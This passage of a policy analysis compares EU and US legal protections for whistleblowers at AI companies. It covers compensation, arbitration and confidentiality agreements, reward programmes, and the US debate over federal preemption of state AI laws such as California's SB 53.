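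Similarly, an employee whose right to live in the United States depends on an employer's visa sponsorship could lose that right long before winning a case. The federal bill does not mention immigration status. Gitau and colleagues propose temporary work authorisation while a complaint is pending.

In the EU, the amount of compensation depends on national law. Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act 2014, amended in 2022 to implement the Directive, allows up to five years' pay for a whistleblower's dismissal. The maximum for someone earning the equivalent of $300,000 a year would be $1.5 million. A person who lost only one year's pay could expect much less, because Irish law does not automatically double the loss. The employee normally has six months to bring a claim. If the employee applies within 21 days of dismissal, a court can order the employer to keep paying them until the case ends.

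The federal bill has no fine for retaliation, so the company's main cost would be what it paid the employee. A payment of $600,000 would be 0.01 per cent of the $6 billion that Gitau and colleagues give as an example of one company's annual spending on stock compensation. They propose a fine of up to 1 per cent of worldwide annual revenue per violation, which would be up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. The Directive requires "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties for retaliation but lets member states set the amounts.

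### Arbitration and confidentiality agreements

Many American employment contracts require disputes to go to a private arbitrator instead of open court. The Directive and the federal bill both invalidate these requirements for whistleblower claims if the employee agreed to them before the dispute began. SB 53 does not, and California could not add such a ban as easily as Congress could, because the Federal Arbitration Act generally overrides state laws that single out arbitration agreements.

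The Directive also prevents a company from holding a whistleblower liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or disclosing trade secrets, as long as the person had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. It does not excuse a separate crime committed to obtain the information, such as hacking into a colleague's account.

The federal bill would likewise stop a company from using a contract to take away the protections it gives employees. But an employee who doesn't know this may still stay silent. According to Sayidali and colleagues, a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that broad agreements discourage reporting even when no court would enforce them.

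Securities law deals with this problem through Rule 21F-17, which makes it illegal to impede someone from communicating with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about a possible breach. The SEC can penalise a company for the wording of an agreement even if the agreement never stopped anyone from reporting. It brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 financial year, and one ended in an $18 million penalty. Companies still use such agreements, which Sayidali and colleagues take as a sign that the agreements still work for them. This continued use also suggests that the rule has not fully solved the problem.

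Gitau and colleagues propose a similar rule for AI companies. SB 53 already bars frontier developers from making or enforcing contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. The Directive requires penalties for anyone who hinders or tries to hinder reporting, and a national authority could apply those penalties to a contract that deters reporting. The federal bill has no equivalent to either rule.

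### What makes people report

There is little direct evidence on which of these features matter most for AI workers. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines cases from 1978 to 2020 in 15 industries. Beri and Baker drew the cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US advocacy group, and recorded 58 details about each case from interviews, news reports and academic sources.

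Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83 per cent eventually reported outside it. Between 57 and 67 per cent suffered retaliation, and 20 to 30 per cent lost their jobs unjustly. These figures are ranges because some information was missing. Fear of retaliation was a deterrent in at least 43 per cent of cases, and doubt that anyone would act in at least 40 per cent.

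The sample contains only people who reported, and mostly people whose reports succeeded and became well known. It cannot show how often whistleblowers in general suffer retaliation, or whether a particular channel would have persuaded a silent colleague to speak. Beri and Baker acknowledge these limits and point out that other research has found that whistleblowers tend to move towards outside recipients, which makes that result more reliable. The result supports protecting external reports as well as internal ones, as all three laws do.

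Besides protection against retaliation, Beri and Baker want an AI whistleblower office to accept anonymous reports, secure its systems, advise people who are unsure whether they have grounds to report, and employ enough staff. Their data give little direct support for anonymity, since only 13 per cent of the whistleblowers sought it, but they reasonably reply that anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to become famous and enter the sample. The case for more staff rests on the SEC, which received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and, according to critics they cite, had only 30 to 50 people to sort them. The AI Office's three recipients would struggle with even a small fraction of that many tips.

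Beri and Baker also recommend paying whistleblowers. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US derivatives markets, pay 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from a tip. Money was a motive in 27 per cent of the 30 cases, but only four of the whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them. Beri and Baker cite better evidence from a review of experiments, which found that rewards make people more likely to report. The review found conflicting evidence on whether payment weakens moral motives, which appeared to be present in at least 87 per cent of the 30 cases. Rewards may also attract false tips, although Beri and Baker argue that these do little harm if the office rejects them reliably.

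The Directive lets member states offer whistleblowers financial assistance during legal proceedings but does not require rewards, and AIWI notes that the AI Office pays none. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Whistleblower Protection Act offers rewards. Members of Congress introduced bills in April and November 2025 to create a whistleblower incentive programme under US export-control law, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*. Such a programme could encourage people to report AI chip smuggling.

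The size of a reward would depend on the fines each law allows. At the SEC's rates, a €15 million fine under the AI Act would bring a whistleblower €1.5 million to €4.5 million. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so a whistleblower could receive at most $300,000 for one violation, which is one year's salary in the earlier example. The employee in Report B would receive nothing under this model, because the company broke no law and would not be fined.

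## What the EU example shows in the US dispute over federal and state law

The EU has one AI Act and one whistleblower directive for its 27 countries, while the United States has differing state laws and federal bills that have not passed. Hardly anyone in the US dispute explicitly uses this contrast to argue that, if 27 countries could agree on one system, Congress should replace the state laws with one of its own. That argument would also misdescribe how the EU protects whistleblowers.

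### Who cites the EU

Commentators who compare the two systems mostly draw other conclusions. Cleary Gottlieb's survey describes Grassley's bill, SB 53 and the AI Office's tool, but only to advise companies to review their internal reporting systems. Dataversity's *Comparing EU and U.S. State Laws on AI* contrasts the AI Act with an American "patchwork of rules that vary in focus, definitions, and enforcement", but it covers AI rules in general and is written for companies that must comply with both systems. According to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*, Karl Koch of AIWI compared the AI Office's tool with American practice and said that US regulators also accept tips from abroad, even though they can do little to protect the people who send them.

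Gitau and colleagues come closest to using foreign law in the American debate. Their amendments to Grassley's bill draw on research by AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA) into whistleblower statutes in other jurisdictions. They conclude that Congress should pass a stronger version of the bill, but they rely mainly on American precedents.

The leading statements for and against preemption do not draw on the Directive. In July 2026 Bullock called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", as quoted in *What They're Saying*, published by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. The remark implies that the bill is better than the AI Act, but it cannot be a judgement about whistleblower law, because the bill contains no whistleblower protection.

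### How uniform the EU's rules are

The EU's AI rules are largely uniform. The first recital of the AI Act states that the Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless it authorises them to do so. This is close to what Americans call preemption. One exception is that a member state may give workers more protection when their employers use AI.

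Article 25 of the EU Whistleblower Directive lets member states adopt or keep rules more favourable to whistleblowers and forbids them from using transposition as a reason to reduce existing protection. The Directive therefore sets a minimum, and 27 national laws determine what a worker can claim.

Those laws differ in ways that matter to AI workers. Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act covers a danger to any individual's health or safety, even if no one has broken a law. The employee in Report B, who warns of a lawful danger that might injure 20 people, could therefore have protection in Ireland that the Directive does not require. Germany's Whistleblower Protection Act instead lists the kinds of lawbreaking that people can report. Koivula and Koch write that member states have restricted public disclosure to different degrees and that some national authorities do not accept anonymous reports.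 Belgium offers whistleblowers psychological support and help with legal costs through a public institution.

Some national laws also fell short of the minimum. Besides faults in scope and in protection against retaliation, the European Commission in its 2024 report criticised the conditions that some countries set for protection and their exemptions from liability. Many countries also passed their laws late. Germany's took effect in July 2023, about eighteen months after the deadline. In March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Germany to pay €34 million for the delay and imposed smaller penalties on Czechia, Hungary, Estonia and Luxembourg. It had already penalised Poland in 2024. These rulings concerned only the delays, not whether the laws eventually passed are adequate.

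Whether a national law covers the AI Act without an amendment depends on its wording. Ireland's statute covers breaches of almost any legal obligation, which should include the AI Act because the Act binds companies directly. Germany's list dates from 2023, a year before the EU adopted the AI Act. Without an amendment, a German employee would have to fit the report under another heading, such as product safety. That might work for a defective high-risk system but would be harder for Report A, which concerns the cybersecurity of a general-purpose model.

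The German employee could also argue that Article 87, as part of a regulation, extends whistleblower protection to the AI Act without any national law. The employer could reply that Article 87 merely refers to a directive, and that directives impose duties on member states, not on private companies. National courts must interpret national law in line with EU law as far as the wording of the national law allows, which would help the employee but would not guarantee protection.

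### The case for one national standard

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It called for a "minimally burdensome national standard—not 50 discordant State ones" (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws.

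The order has had limited legal effect. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The Justice Department did join a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's AI law. The state replaced that law in May 2026 before any court had ruled on the suits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Jung, of the think tank TechFreedom, points out that a lawsuit can challenge only one law at a time and that only Congress can preempt state law broadly.

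In January 2026 a group of organisations asked Congress to temporarily preempt certain state AI laws. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026), they argued that differing state rules raise compliance costs, which companies pass on to consumers and which small firms cannot absorb. They also objected that a few states could set policy for the whole country. This concern has some basis, since California's law applies to most of the leading developers. But the signatories were discussing rules on AI products and businesses and did not mention whistleblowers.

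Obernolte and Trahan include whistleblower protection in their case for federal law. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), the Great American AI Act would turn the leading state laws on transparency, audits and retaliation into national standards, which "belong and can be better implemented at the federal level". State attorneys general could also enforce the federal rules, so the federal government would not be "a single point of failure".

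The draft's whistleblower protections, however, would not fully match the state standards, because they cover only violations of federal law. If the draft displaced SB 53's employee protections along with that law's safety rules, covered employees in California would lose protection for warning about catastrophic risks that involve no legal violation. A court might let the state's ban on retaliation stand because it regulates employment rather than AI development, but the draft does not make this clear.

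The number of other state laws the draft would displace is also uncertain, because it depends on how courts interpret "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. The draft defines development to include training a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. Trahan's office names the three state laws on frontier developers, a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on labelling AI-generated content. Bullock expects courts to go further, because in similar cases they have considered what a state law does as well as what it says. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect dictated how slaughterhouses operated.

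On this reading, the draft would also preempt Texas's ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, and perhaps state laws on chatbots for children. Many general state whistleblower statutes currently protect employees who report violations of such laws. Preemption would remove that protection even if the whistleblower statutes themselves stayed the same.

The FRONTIER Act is narrower. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes a ban on new state obligations for AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. It names SB 53 and its New York and Illinois counterparts as the targets. Since whistleblower protection is not one of the three areas, California's protection for warnings of catastrophic risk might survive.

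The bill would not add any federal protection, however. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticises it for giving whistleblowers no way to report a violation. The paper also objects that preemption would begin at once and never expire, while the federal system of outside auditors would take years to set up. During those years, an employee might have neither a state nor a federal audit rule to invoke. *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that the preemption clause could remain in force even if a court struck down the federal transparency duties.

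Trahan has since moved towards the bill's critics. On 19 November 2026 her office published a new summary calling for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Broadband Breakfast expects the new wording to shape the debate in the next House.

### Why critics reject the trade

Opposition to preemption is broad. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz had promoted the moratorium. In June 2026 more than 200 state legislators, 104 of them Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to drop preemption from the Obernolte–Trahan plan, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Jung adds that Anthropic wanted courts to interpret the draft's preemption narrowly, so not all of the industry supports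 the broad version.

Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), from whistleblower organisations, treats the 99–1 vote as a bipartisan consensus against preemption. But the moratorium would have suspended state laws without putting federal safety rules in their place, so the vote does not show how senators would vote on a bill that replaced the state rules with federal ones.

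The signatories support Grassley's bill as a federal floor but say that Congress must never accept preemption of state law in exchange for it, mainly because employees would keep only "the right to report violations of laws that no longer exist". Judge-made protection, which the signatories say exists in 47 states, would lose its force in the same way because it depends on each state's public policy.

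This argument is strongest against a bill like the 2025 moratorium and applies less to one that replaces state duties with equivalent federal ones. A California employee could report a breach of the FRONTIER Act under section 1102.5, because it covers federal as well as state statutes. An employee in a state without a similar law could have no protection for the same report, which is a reason to include whistleblower protection in any bill that creates new federal duties.

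Bullock considers it reasonable for stronger federal rules on catastrophic risk to preempt state ones. He wants a federal system because only the federal government has the staff, expertise and legal authority to supervise frontier developers closely. Illinois, for instance, will require outside audits, but its law does not give a state agency explicit power to write detailed rules for the auditors, whom the AI companies will choose and pay. Still, he judged the Great American AI Act harmful overall as drafted, chiefly because it would also block future state laws. States have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has, and he fears that a 2026 compromise could remain in place while the technology outgrows it.

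Gitau and colleagues address a different problem, which is that Grassley's bill does not cover reports that a company has broken a state AI law. They want Congress to cover these reports and to protect reports made to state regulators and attorneys general. Otherwise, a researcher who reported a breach of SB 53's safety rules might have no federal protection. They admit that a federal claim based on state law would complicate the courts' work, but they note that the Whistleblower Protection Act already covers violations of "any law, rule, or regulation". Such general wording would also still apply when state laws change. Colorado's 2024 law, one of their examples, had already been replaced when they published.

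Other advocates put more weight on the states. Tech Policy Press' *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* argues that states can create a national framework without Congress by aligning the wording of their laws. The whistleblower lawyers Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg favour federal protection in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026) because they find the state laws inconsistent and often unsuited to AI, but they would still welcome action by either level of government.

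### Which position the EU example supports

The answer depends on whether the question is about AI rules or whistleblower protection. The table separates the two.

| Law or proposal | Rules for AI developers | Whistleblower protection |
|---|---|---|
| EU | One set of rules; little room for national additions | A minimum that national laws may exceed |
| Great American AI Act | Federal rules; state rules on development displaced for three years | Covers reports of federal violations; general state laws survive |
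| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Federal rules; state rules displaced in three areas | None |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | None | A federal floor |

The EU example supports a federal floor for whistleblower protection, but not the removal of stronger state protection. It also gives supporters of preempting state AI rules a better precedent than they have claimed, because the EU AI Act largely prevents member states from writing their own. The Act also imposes extensive duties, though, so European whistleblowers still have many breaches they can report. Among the American positions, Bullock's is closest to this combination. He would accept narrow preemption in return for strong federal rules, and he regards Grassley's bill as the model for whistleblower protection.

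The EU example does not directly support the proposal by Gitau and colleagues. The Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law and leaves protection for reports about purely national law to the member states. This limit has little effect on AI workers in Europe, where most AI rules come from the EU. In the United States, most of the rules written for AI developers come from the states, so a federal law with the same limit would leave out most of what an employee might report. The proposed amendment makes sense for this reason, although it would matter less if Congress passed comprehensive AI rules.

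The usual argument for uniformity is also weaker for whistleblower laws than for AI rules. A developer typically offers the same model in every state, so conflicting rules on how to build it could be expensive or impossible to follow. A ban on retaliation applies to employees where they work and does not require changing the model. A company with staff in several states already deals with differing state employment laws, and it can adopt the most protective whistleblower policy for all its staff.

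Several differences limit the comparison. Most European workers have general protection against unfair dismissal, so they have some protection even where a whistleblower law has a gap. An American at-will employee may have none, which makes a federal floor more valuable in the United States than the Directive is in Europe. The EU can also order its member states to pass laws and ask a court to penalise those that do not. Congress cannot give state legislatures such orders, so an American floor would have to be a federal right that employees can enforce themselves. The Directive has also covered the AI Act for only four months. The EU example shows that common AI rules and varied whistleblower laws can coexist, but not yet that the combination works well for AI employees.

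The variation among European countries is a good argument for one federal statute instead of fifty state ones, but it does not require Congress to cap protection. Germany's delay left workers without the promised protection for a year and a half, and employees in different countries still cannot be sure that their national law covers the AI Act. Supporters of preemption could argue that Congress would avoid both problems with a single statute that takes effect everywhere on the same day. That statute would still take effect everywhere on the same day if California offered more protection.

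A stronger version of the reply is that it can be hard to decide which law offers more protection. SB 53, for example, has stronger rules on internal reporting than Grassley's bill but protects far fewer people. If Congress preserved only "more protective" state laws, a court would have to decide whether to compare whole statutes or individual provisions. Congress could avoid that dispute by stating that the federal law does not reduce any right an employee has under state law. An employee in California could then rely on the federal definition of who is protected and still use the state's reporting process where it applies.
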